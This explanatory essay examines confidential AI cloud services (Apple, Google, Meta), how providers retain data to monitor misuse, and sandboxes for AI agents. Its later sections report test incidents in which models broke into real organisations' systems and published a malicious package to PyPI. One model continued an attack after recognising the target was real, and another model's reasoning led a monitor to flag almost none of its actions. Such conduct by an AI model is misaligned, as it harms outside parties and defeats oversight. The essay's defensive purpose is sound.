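Apple gives researchers more access than most cloud companies do. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual version of a server that anyone with a suitable Mac can run, modify and attack. Apple also publishes the source code of some important parts, including the program that filters logs, under a licence that limits its use. It offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs the attacker's own code with full permissions, and up to $250,000 for one that obtains users' request data.

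In 2026 Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of the security company Sentry, $150,000 under this programme for a serious flaw (Amir, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, 2026). According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the flaw was in the program that prepares a server at start-up. An attacker who could supply the server's configuration could write files with the highest privileges. Selmanaj used this to redirect telemetry, the server's reports on its own operation, to a machine he controlled. The telemetry included reports about the model's work.

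The finding counts against Apple's guarantee because, although the servers had no remote login, the start-up program had similar powers and did not check its input carefully enough. It also counts in favour of Apple's openness, since Selmanaj found the flaw with research tools that Apple provides and might not have found it in a closed system. The attack needed control over a server's configuration, which ordinary users do not have.

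Apple also pays an independent auditor to examine how it prepares and verifies the servers, and it publishes the auditor's reports every quarter. The April 2026 report covers the preceding twelve months. The auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services, so the reports support the claim that the servers are genuine but not the claim that the software does not keep users' requests.

### Google's Private AI Compute

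Google's service runs Gemini models for phones and other devices on the company's own AI chips. The security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing it in 2025 and reported the results in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). One important difference from Apple's design is that, in the version reviewed, the phone did not itself compare the server's attestation with a public log. Instead, the phone encrypted its request so that a key held in Google's internal key store could decrypt it. The store would decrypt the request only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issued the token after checking the server's attestation.

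This design protects users well against a dishonest administrator, because no single employee controls all the necessary parts. It gives little protection against Google itself. Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google could expose user data if it decided to do so "as a whole organization", for example by having Borg Prime issue false tokens to an altered server that sent copies elsewhere. Hiding internet addresses would then protect individuals from being singled out but would not stop the copying. The auditors considered Google's power to do this unavoidable, since Google designs the chips that process the readable data, and they knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had left out.

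Their other findings were less serious. Someone who observed the timing of traffic through the relay might identify a user under certain conditions, although Google replied that the large number of simultaneous users makes this difficult. The auditors also worried about error messages, which Google's engineers could read after a crash. Google explained that it marks all processing of user data and automatically strips variable text from any message produced there. An engineer could disable this by changing the code or configuration, and Google relies on code review to catch such a change. Google's servers therefore keep a general mechanism for writing messages and filter its output, whereas Apple left that mechanism out.

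The review did not cover the AMD-based platform that isolates several of the servers. The auditors lacked permission to test crashes themselves, so they watched over a shared screen while Google ran the tests, and they could not confirm that user data never reached other programs.

At that time Google published hashes of the server programs but did not yet let outsiders inspect the attestation evidence. It promised to allow inspection to reduce what it called the threat of "undiscoverable modification". According to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google released a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of another independent audit in September 2026. Devices will be able to check the software before they send personal data, which would bring the service closer to Apple's.

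The same announcement, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), introduced a plan to give up stateless computation so that Google's assistants can remember earlier conversations across a user's devices. Google would encrypt the stored memory and keep the keys only on those devices. When the user asks something, the device would open a protected connection, and an isolated server would decrypt the memory, answer, add anything new to the memory and encrypt it again. A court could then order Google to hand over the stored memory but would get only ciphertext. The assistant would remember the patient's diagnosis, but a copy of the letter's contents would remain in storage after the reply.

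### Meta's Private Processing and its private chat

Meta built Private Processing so that a model could summarize WhatsApp users' messages without Meta being able to read them. It runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics processors. Meta (2025) describes handling requests much as Apple does, with anonymous credentials, an outside relay and servers without remote login. The user's device checks the server's attestation against a log that another company keeps. Only approved kinds of log messages, such as errors, may leave the isolated area.

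On 13 May 2026 Meta extended the system to general conversation with a feature called Incognito Chat. Meta says it does not save these conversations, which disappear from the user's screen by default (Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp*, 2026). It said that, unlike Incognito Chat, other companies' incognito modes still let the provider see the questions and answers (The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*).

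Two security firms examined Private Processing in 2025. NCC Group reported 21 findings and Trail of Bits 28, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. CyberInsider summarizes NCC Group's verdict as a strong privacy design with critical dependencies. Trail of Bits rated eight of its findings high in severity and explains several of them in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

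The most instructive flaw concerned configuration files that the server loaded after the hardware had computed the hash of its software. A dishonest Meta employee could have used them to make the genuine program load hostile code, which could have copied every message while the attestation remained valid. The hash also did not cover the tables that list attached devices for the operating system, so a malicious host could have added a fake device with access to protected memory. Selmanaj's attack on Apple's system also began with configuration data; in both systems, the designers had protected the program better than the information it received at start-up.

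Trail of Bits also found that Meta's attestation reports contained no fresh random number from the user's device, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have reused its report and keys indefinitely. The software also accepted whatever version number the firmware reported, so old, vulnerable firmware without AMD's security updates could pass as new.

Meta fixed all of these before the launch. In total it resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four, and explained why it left the other eight, which were minor, unaddressed. Trail of Bits concluded that the approach can work and that the flaws were in Meta's implementation. But outsiders still could not fully rebuild the server software from its source, and the audits took place months before Incognito Chat existed. Researchers have since shown that an attack on attested connections also affected the system.

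| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute | Meta's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the code? | Anyone can examine the machine code of each release; source code is available for selected parts | Hashes only in 2025; a public record of the server software since September 2026 | Meta promised researchers the machine code and some source code; full rebuilding was not yet possible at the audit |
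| Who approves updates? | Apple, including on Google's servers | Google | Meta, while another company keeps the log |
| What leaves the isolated area? | The reply, and measurements and messages specified in advance | The reply and filtered messages; encrypted memory is planned | The reply and approved kinds of log messages |
| What did outsiders find? | A serious start-up flaw; separate audits cover only how Apple prepares the servers | Minor flaws, and a continuing ability of Google as a whole to divert data | 49 findings, including eight that Trail of Bits rated high |

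### The power to approve new software

Each company approves the software for its own service, without needing the consent of a hospital, a patient group or a regulator. Suppose Apple decided to train its models on users' requests. Its engineers could write and sign a release that copies every letter into an archive, then enter that release in the public log. The patient's phone would confirm that the release was signed by Apple and listed in the log, then send the letter.

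The owners of all three systems can therefore still repurpose future requests. At best, the designs prevent them from doing so secretly. Google's 2025 design did not prevent even that, because Google could have altered its servers without leaving evidence that outsiders could examine.

The systems protect past requests as long as they store nothing. A new release cannot recover a letter that the old software deleted, so a new owner or a court would find no archive like the one OpenAI had to preserve. Google's planned memory would weaken this protection. If Google approved hostile software after a user had relied on the memory for three years, the user's device could unlock all three years for that software the next time the user asked a question.

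Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of entering it in the log, or sooner if an update replaces it. Outsiders can see immediately that a new release exists, but they may have to wait almost three months to learn what it does, and even then they mostly have machine code to read. A harmful release that handled 10 million requests a day could collect 900 million requests before the deadline.

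The company also supplies the software that checks servers against the log. Apple could change the iPhone's operating system, and Meta could change WhatsApp, to accept servers outside the log. Either change would leave traces on millions of devices, where a researcher might find them. A government that wanted secret access could demand such a change, as Britain demanded a change to Apple's encrypted storage. The log would make it hard for the company to obey secretly, but would not give it a legal right to refuse.

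The companies reply that they promised visibility and built the means to enforce it. Apple calls the publication of its software an "enforceable guarantee", because phones reject any software not listed in the public log and Apple cannot remove a release from the log without detection. Meta set itself the rule that any attempt to weaken the protection must either stop the system or become publicly discoverable. Google accepts that it keeps final power over its own hardware, and its auditors agreed that no practical design would remove that power. All three can also argue that they need to approve new software quickly, since a flaw like the one Selmanaj found may require an urgent fix.

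This is a reasonable defence of a well-monitored promise. Such a promise gives the patient more protection than an ordinary privacy policy, because an open change would alert journalists, regulators and competitors, and users could stop sending letters. That protection depends on somebody reading each release and on the warning reaching users in time.

A stronger version would need someone outside the company to approve updates. In Mortensen's example, the user's device accepts a program only if it is in the log and on a list of reviewed programs. If an independent body kept that list for a hospital's patients, Apple could not repurpose their letters on its own. The reviewers would need the skill to understand each release and enough staff to approve a security fix within hours, and patients would have to trust them not to give in to the company or a government. *OpenPcc* (2026) proposes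 an open design on widely available processors, which would make such reviews easier, but a hospital that adopted it would still have to decide who signs the updates.

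## The conflict between unreadable data and watching for misuse

Apple's Private Cloud Compute deletes each request and hides who sent it, so nobody can connect two requests from the same person. This protects the patient with the hospital letter, but it would protect a criminal equally well, and some criminals can be detected only by connecting their requests.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student or a network administrator might ask either question. Together the questions may be preparation for a break-in, but a filter that checks one conversation at a time and keeps no data from it cannot connect them.

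A guarantee that nobody keeps requests therefore removes evidence needed for another safeguard, monitoring for misuse. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the research firm Greyhound, interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to what to retain and who should hold it.

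### Anthropic's 30-day rule

When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic began storing all requests to its strongest Claude models for 30 days. Until then, many business customers had used its models under zero data retention, with nothing stored.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the reasons. The company had seen attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it spread over many sessions and accounts. Some attackers had stolen a business customer's login details. An attacker who logs in this way looks like the customer, so the provider can detect the theft only by noticing a change in how the account is used, which requires a record of earlier use. Anthropic also wanted to catch misbehaviour by the models, since they now carry out long tasks with little supervision.

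Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company wrote that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same.

Anthropic promised not to train new models on the stored data or use it for anything except safety, and to log every time an employee opens it. *Covered Models*, which sets out the current terms, adds that automated systems review the data by default and that Anthropic deletes it after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it longer. The rule applies on every platform that offers these models, including other companies' clouds. In lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one user objected that an earlier wording, deletion "in almost all cases", let Anthropic keep data as long as it wanted. The current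 wording is narrower, but it sets no time limit on either exception.

All of these protections are promises about how an archive will be handled. The archive still exists, so a court or an intruder can reach it. The 30-day limit reduces how much they could obtain, since a service with 10 million requests a day would hold about 300 million at any moment instead of several years' worth. But the limit also makes misuse harder to detect, because an attacker who waits five weeks between steps never has two of them in the archive at once.

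### Moving the archive to the customer

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) recounts that businesses pushed back. At the start of September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. A customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this data for signs of stolen logins or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any flag to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review it.

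Regulated firms had asked for this because the law often restricts who may see their material. A law firm's staff, for example, may read privileged client documents that an outside reviewer may not. But the customer's security team now has to staff the queue of alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

Alerting the customer works well when a thief or an employee misuses the customer's password, because the customer is then a victim and wants to know. But if the customer's management is running the dangerous project, the alert goes to the people responsible. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering the arrangement only to eligible organizations, and it still filters individual requests. An unknown person who opens an ordinary account stays under the 30-day rule. The large customers' privacy therefore depends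 partly on Anthropic having already judged them trustworthy.

### How Private Safety Processing works

On 19 August, about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI previewed its own approach in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The paper commits the company to keep offering zero retention to eligible business customers. It also describes Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across requests without showing the requests to OpenAI's staff.

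Suppose a hospital uses an OpenAI model to explain letters to its patients, with OpenAI's approval for zero retention. The model reads a letter on OpenAI's servers and writes the explanation, and automated filters examine this one exchange. If a filter refers the exchange for further study, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the letter and the explanation and writes both to cloud storage that the hospital controls. The record stays there for 30 days. According to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's account of OpenAI's technical guide, the hospital must not delete the record sooner, and OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are but no copies.

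Automated software then examines related records together. If it finds a pattern that suggests misuse, the hospital receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only a category, such as the type of activity, and a severity level, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The hospital can investigate with its own records and can choose to show some of them to OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

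Only some of this is an inability guarantee.

| Part of the design | What holds it in place |
|---|---|
| OpenAI discards the letter after answering | Policy. The model reads plain text on OpenAI's servers, and the hospital cannot see whether a copy remains |
| OpenAI cannot open a stored record by itself | Encryption, if the hospital has turned on its own keys |
| The records stay in the hospital's storage | The hospital's control of its cloud account |
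| The check looks only for misuse | Policy. OpenAI chooses the categories and the sampling rule |
| OpenAI's staff see only a category and a severity | OpenAI's software, which its announcement gave customers no means of inspecting |
| The hospital stays on these terms | Policy. OpenAI can move a customer to terms that let staff read flagged content |

The encryption does limit access to the records. According to Convective, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record when the customer's keys are in use, so the check can read old records only while the hospital lets it use the hospital's key. An intruder who broke into OpenAI a week later would find an index but no letters.

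But the encryption protects only the stored record, and OpenAI's servers had the letter in readable form before encrypting it. Convective notes that OpenAI's commitment concerns its "personnel", so it doesn't prevent automated systems from processing everything. OpenAI's announcement describes neither an isolated processor nor attestation for the stage before encryption.

OpenAI can still keep content under zero retention, as the exception for images of child sexual abuse shows. American law requires the company to report such images, so when a filter flags one, it keeps the image for a person to review. A photograph of a child's rash, sent to a hospital's assistant, could be flagged by mistake. The reason for the exception is good, but it means that the service can show customers' content to employees, and that a policy determines which content they see.

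The sampling rule also affects how much misuse the system can detect. A careful attacker makes each request look harmless, so the filters refer few of them and the later check depends on the sample. Suppose, for illustration, that a project takes 20 requests and the system stores each with an independent chance of 5 per cent. The chance of storing at least two, the minimum needed to see a connection, is 1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 26 per cent. At a 20 per cent storage rate, it rises to 93 per cent. Any provider that samples must choose between missing more harmful projects and storing more innocent requests.

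An attacker could also divide the work between accounts at two companies. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to detect, but if the check reads each company's storage separately, it covers only half the project at a time.

### Who can recognize a false alarm

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people who misuse the service. If its check catches 95 per cent of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it will raise 95 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

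If *b* is the share of accounts that misuse the service, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the probability that a flagged account is guilty is

**P(misuse | alert) = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))**

With these figures, only 8.7 per cent of flagged accounts would be guilty, so a provider that suspended every flagged account would cut off more than ten innocent customers for each guilty one. If the provider repeated the check every month and errors were independent from month to month, it would wrongly flag about 11,900 accounts at least once in a year.

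This problem is manageable where employees may read the content. At 20 minutes per alert, one person could review all 1,095 in about nine weeks. Anthropic acknowledges that a person who looks at a flag can confirm real misuse and clear false positives. OpenAI's staff would see only the category and severity of each alert. They could start with the most severe, but a security tester hired by a company to attack its own network would produce the same category as a criminal hacker, and perhaps the same severity.

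To make half of the alerts correct without missing any more misusers, the provider would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in 10,500, a tenth of its present level. It could also run a second automated check on every flagged account. If that check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, 90 true alerts and one false one would remain. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because both checks analyse the same text and the security tester's requests resemble an attack. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 500 false alarms would remain, and only 15 per cent of the alerts would be correct.

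A contract separates the tester from the burglar, but it may not appear anywhere in the requests. The customer knows about the contract, so an honest customer is often the best judge of whether the work is legitimate. OpenAI's appeal procedure makes some use of this knowledge. An innocent customer has a reason to share its records, which a guilty one usually lacks, so a suspension followed by an appeal could tell them apart in many cases. The procedure works least well for the customers who most needed zero retention. A law firm or a hospital may be unable to show OpenAI the conversations that would clear it, because they belong to a client or a patient.

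Gogia describes the disagreement as one about evidence. He says Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wants the provider to hold the alert and the customer to hold the case. He adds that zero retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. The customer seems the right party to investigate stolen passwords. But if the customer intends harm, someone independent has to see some of the content eventually, or the provider has to punish people based on an 8.7 per cent probability.

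### A check that can read everything

A provider could check for misuse inside an isolated processor that its own staff cannot open. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support safety checks without routine human access, and give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also says that appeals, incidents and software updates remain unsolved problems.

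Such a check would keep the letters from curious employees, but it would still read every letter it was given and report what it found. Changing only the list of categories would make software that looks for biological weapons projects look instead for patients who ask about abortion, or employees talking to a journalist. Security researchers made the same complaint about the hidden list of targets in Apple's plan to scan photos on phones. Isolation makes the danger worse in one way, because nobody outside the processor can watch what the check is doing.

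One remedy is to limit the output. If the check can report only one of ten categories at one of four levels of severity, or nothing, it has 41 possible results. Each result carries at most log₂ 41, or about 5.4 bits of information, roughly as much as a single character, so no one could reconstruct the hospital letter from it. But an operator who chooses the question can do a lot of harm with even one bit, which is enough to answer "Does this patient have HIV?" With 20 yes-or-no questions, an operator could distinguish about a million possibilities. The software therefore has to fix the questions and the length of the answer, and limit how often it answers.

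Users could confirm that these restrictions are in force if the provider published the check's code and entered it in a transparency log. If a government then ordered the provider to add a category, the new version would appear in the log before it could examine anything.

Publication works better for the program around the classifier than for the classifier itself. A modern classifier is a trained model, so reading its code does not reveal what it will flag, and nobody can give its weights the line-by-line inspection that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended for software. Publishing the weights would also let attackers reword their requests on their own computers until the classifier no longer flagged them. A sensible compromise is to publish the part that restricts the output, log a hash of the weights so that any change is visible, and let independent reviewers test the classifier in private.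 They could send it conversations about abortion or trade unions and confirm that it does not flag them. These tests would not rule out a hidden trigger that nobody thought to test for.

OpenAI's design includes the further protection of telling the customer about every alert. A hospital that received alerts about its patients' politics would know that something was wrong. However, a customer who is misusing the system also gets a warning to stop or move elsewhere. A provider could delay notice for the most dangerous categories, but a government would want such a secret category for surveillance.

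### What the companies have deployed

OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. OpenAI's central claim is that the system follows patterns while nobody at the company reads the requests. According to The Next Web's August article *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, outsiders could not check this claim until the promised white paper appeared. The paper is now out, but it only describes the system. Gogia considers verification the hard part, since security companies have worked with derived signals for a generation.

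In late November OpenAI listed two fallback arrangements alongside the main one. After giving a customer written notice, it can declare a model ineligible for zero retention for that customer and store the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, which its staff review only if the law requires it. Alternatively, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can retain content that its classifiers flag and have people read it, which allows human review when an alert is not enough. By default, OpenAI logs requests from business customers without special approval for up to 30 days, which is similar to Anthropic's rule.

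Anthropic moved in the other direction. Pogorelec (2026) reported on 25 November in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards had entered public beta. The 30-day rule remains the default for Anthropic's strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, released that month. Until the new system is fully available, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal work, though Anthropic may withdraw this option, including in response to misuse.

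AWS's *Data retention* says that customers who use Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 on Amazon's cloud service must authorize Amazon to review their content. Previously, they had to let Amazon share it with the model's provider. The change keeps their requests away from Anthropic, but they have to trust Amazon's staff and rules instead.

OpenAI's new protection does not cover the patient at home. When the company announced it, Axios reported that zero retention did not apply to the Free, Plus, Go and Pro versions of ChatGPT, so the ordinary consumer settings still apply to a letter sent from a personal account.

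## Sandboxes that limit what an agent can reach

Keeping a hospital letter unreadable does not stop a model from taking a harmful action. Agents write and run their own code, which can delete files, copy records or attack other computers. Suppose the hospital asks a coding agent to repair the program that books its appointments. The model runs on its provider's servers and only produces text. A program called the harness picks out the commands in that text, runs them and returns the results to the model. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times with nobody watching.

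The hospital can run those commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and networks the commands can reach. The forbidden event might be the agent's code opening a patient's record or contacting a computer that the hospital has not listed. The threat model has to include both the agent, which may be good at finding security flaws, and outsiders who plant instructions in material it reads.

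### Layers that confine the code

Programs reach files, memory and the network by sending requests, called system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The simplest sandbox relies on the kernel's ordinary permissions. The hospital runs the agent's code under an account that it has given access only to the booking program's folder. It can also have the kernel refuse kinds of system call that the work does not need. But the agent can still read any other folder that someone has left open to every account.

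A container gives the code its own view of the computer, with only the files, programs and network connections that the container includes. The code cannot open a folder outside that view, even if the folder is carelessly configured. However, all the containers on a machine share one kernel. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and a flaw in the part a server uses can let code break out of its container and take over the whole machine.

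An emulated kernel adds another program between the code and the real kernel. Google's gVisor, for example, handles system calls itself and uses only a limited set of the real kernel's functions. An attacker usually has to break the emulator and then find a flaw in the few functions it uses. Each system call takes longer, so programs that make many of them, such as those that open thousands of small files, slow down the most. Some software does not run because gVisor lacks a feature it needs.

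A small virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the processor's hardware separates it from the host. Amazon's Firecracker can start one in about an eighth of a second, partly because it emulates only a few devices instead of a whole computer. An agent that takes over its virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. A sandbox relies on the hypervisor to protect the host from the guest, whereas trusted execution environments protect a guest's data from the host and so treat the hypervisor as hostile.

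The hospital could also give the agent a separate computer. Even if the agent took over that computer completely, it would not gain control of any other. Staff would have to wipe the computer carefully between jobs, because malicious code can hide in its firmware, the software built into the hardware.

None of these layers controls which outside computers the code may contact, so the hospital needs a firewall outside the sandbox that blocks every connection except those to listed destinations.

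| Layer | Trusted base | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Process permissions | The whole kernel, and the settings of every file and program on the machine | Almost no loss of speed |
| Container | The shared kernel and the container's configuration | Little loss of speed |
| Emulated kernel | The emulator and the parts of the real kernel it uses | Slower system calls; some programs do not run |
| Small virtual machine | The processor, the hypervisor and the few devices it imitates | A short start-up, and memory for a second kernel |
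| Separate hardware | The firmware, the wiping procedure and the network equipment | A whole computer for each agent |
| Closed network | The firewall, its list and every service on the list | Little loss of speed, but the agent cannot look up or download anything unlisted |

A slowdown often matters less for an agent than for an ordinary program, because the agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. If commands take up 10 per cent of a job, a layer that makes them take 30 per cent longer lengthens the whole job by only 3 per cent. The closed network is usually the layer that hinders the agent most, because it cuts off resources the agent could have used.

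### What a package download adds to the trusted base

Like most software, the booking program depends on packages, code that programmers publish for others to use. Python programmers get most of their packages from PyPI, a public registry. If the repair needs a package that the sandbox lacks, the hospital has to decide how to supply it.

In the strictest option, an engineer copies approved packages into the sandbox before the agent starts. The network stays closed, and a malicious package can reach no more than the agent can. But if the agent needs a package that nobody foresaw, it has to stop and ask for it.

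Opening a connection to PyPI avoids that delay but also lets data out, because the agent can publish packages as well as download them. A firewall that checks only the destination cannot distinguish uploads from downloads. A filter that reads each request can, but it has to decrypt the traffic and interpret it correctly, so it becomes part of the trusted base. Even a download request can carry information. If an agent requests a package named after a patient and a diagnosis, it sends both to the registry, and the hospital must then trust everyone who can read the registry's logs to keep that information private.

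Many companies instead run an internal server that keeps copies of packages. The sandbox can contact only this server, but the server usually has its own internet connection for fetching new packages. A flaw in the server's software may let the agent send other requests through it. The security company Rapid7 counts such servers as part of the security boundary when they sit between a capable agent and the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under test got past their isolation through previously unknown flaws in a permitted package service and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face.

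The risk grows with each service added to the list. If each permitted service had an independent 2 per cent chance of containing a flaw that the agent could find and use, the chance that at least one of ten services had such a flaw would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. The hospital can reduce the risk from its package server by giving agents read-only access and keeping the server off the internet while they work. Staff would then fetch new packages between jobs.

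### Test machines that were online by mistake

A sandbox can also fail because nobody closed it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes incidents in a series of capture-the-flag exercises. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic uses them to measure what a model could do in an attacker's hands, so it ran them without the filters that protect its released products.

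An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Each model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines did have access, and neither company knew.

Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It found that a model had broken into the systems of real organizations in six of 141,006 runs, which made up three incidents. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organizations before publishing, and that neither had noticed the break-in.

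Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. When the model could not get the flag from its intended target, it searched further and found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It extracted login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document that told the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on the real PyPI. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into that company's database.

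The third model, an internal research model, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down. It then scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into a real company's application.

In September Anthropic reported that its first review had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That made seven runs in all. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

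In six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, a model used an open connection to break into a real system. This rate doesn't measure how often the barrier failed and left a connection open, because a model that could finish its exercise had little reason to try the outside network. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found the real company, and the research model and the early Opus 4.6 moved on only after their targets had become unreachable. Thousands of uneventful runs could therefore pass without revealing that the network was open. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the same reason for not relying on normal use to expose a gap in protection.

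### An inability that nobody enforced

Someone has to configure a sandbox's network to refuse outside connections, because writing "no internet access" in a prompt has no effect on the network. Testing the configuration means trying an outside connection from inside the sandbox and seeing it fail. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed this the same day. Configuration was also the weak point in the attacks on Apple's and Meta's private clouds.

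A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* clarifies that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape". Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the testing company Irregular also rejected the term "sandbox escape". It adds that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organizations during tests with Irregular. One kind of mistake can therefore expose all the laboratories that use the same testing company.

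The false statement may also have made the models' behaviour worse, because it gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as facts about the environment. An instruction cannot be false in the same way, but a model can still disobey it. When Anthropic replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with a reminder to stay within the exercise, the model stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder was three turns old.

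### How the three models reacted to signs of reality

In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real and continued the attack. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the year shown on the machines, 2026, as a sign of staging. It did not revisit that conclusion, and when security scanners installed the package, it described them as scripted parts of the test.

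The research model also treated the systems it found as simulated for most of its run. It later identified the machine it had broken into as belonging to a real company unconnected to the exercise, and it stopped without being told to.

In July Anthropic observed that only the newest of the three models had stopped, which would fit a pattern of improvement. But it warned that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence, and each incident happened only once, apart from the four similar runs of Opus 4.7.

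Later experiments justified the warning. Anthropic restarted the research model many times from the point where it had recognized the real company, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. In a separate simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, against 22 per cent for the older Opus 4.7. A closed network would have prevented all of these models from reaching a real company.

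### Trying the forbidden connections first

Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A short program could have revealed the mistake by trying forbidden connections from inside the sandbox before each run. For the hospital's coding agent, the program would try to reach a public website by name and by numerical address, then PyPI and the server that holds patient records. The run would start only if every attempt failed.

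The program should also try one permitted connection, which has to succeed. Otherwise a fault in the program could look like a closed network. The program has to run before every session, because someone may have changed a setting since the last one. Even if the checks take a minute, the delay would hardly matter for runs like those in Anthropic's incidents, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

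The test also has to run on every machine that the agent might control. The research model reached the internet through the machines it was meant to attack in the exercise, which were online. A test run only from where the model started could have passed while that route was open.

Attempting connections reveals open routes but seldom reveals unknown flaws in the software meant to close them. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before its own incident. Anthropic therefore asks testing companies to have the model look for a way out before the real test. The model studies the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI is investing in similar tests that run continuously. A failed escape is evidence only about what that model could do in the time it had, so a stronger model needs a new test.

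### A network that starts closed

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a sandbox's network stays closed until someone opens it, so a forgotten setting cuts the agent off instead of leaving it online. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. For cybersecurity tests, it tells outside testers to permit only one connection, to the model's API, through which the harness sends requests to the model. It also wants the testers to keep the API keys outside the sandbox, where the agent's code cannot copy them, and to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

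### A record that does not depend on the model

Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts, which contain a model's reasoning, its commands and the results. The reasoning can mislead whoever reads it. When Anthropic tested one of its model-based monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and results, the system flagged about half.

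A firewall outside the sandbox can record the time and destination of every attempted connection, and the agent's code cannot alter that record unless it also breaks into the firewall. In a sealed test, no connection to an unlisted address should succeed, and a single success is enough to raise an alarm, regardless of what the model wrote about it.

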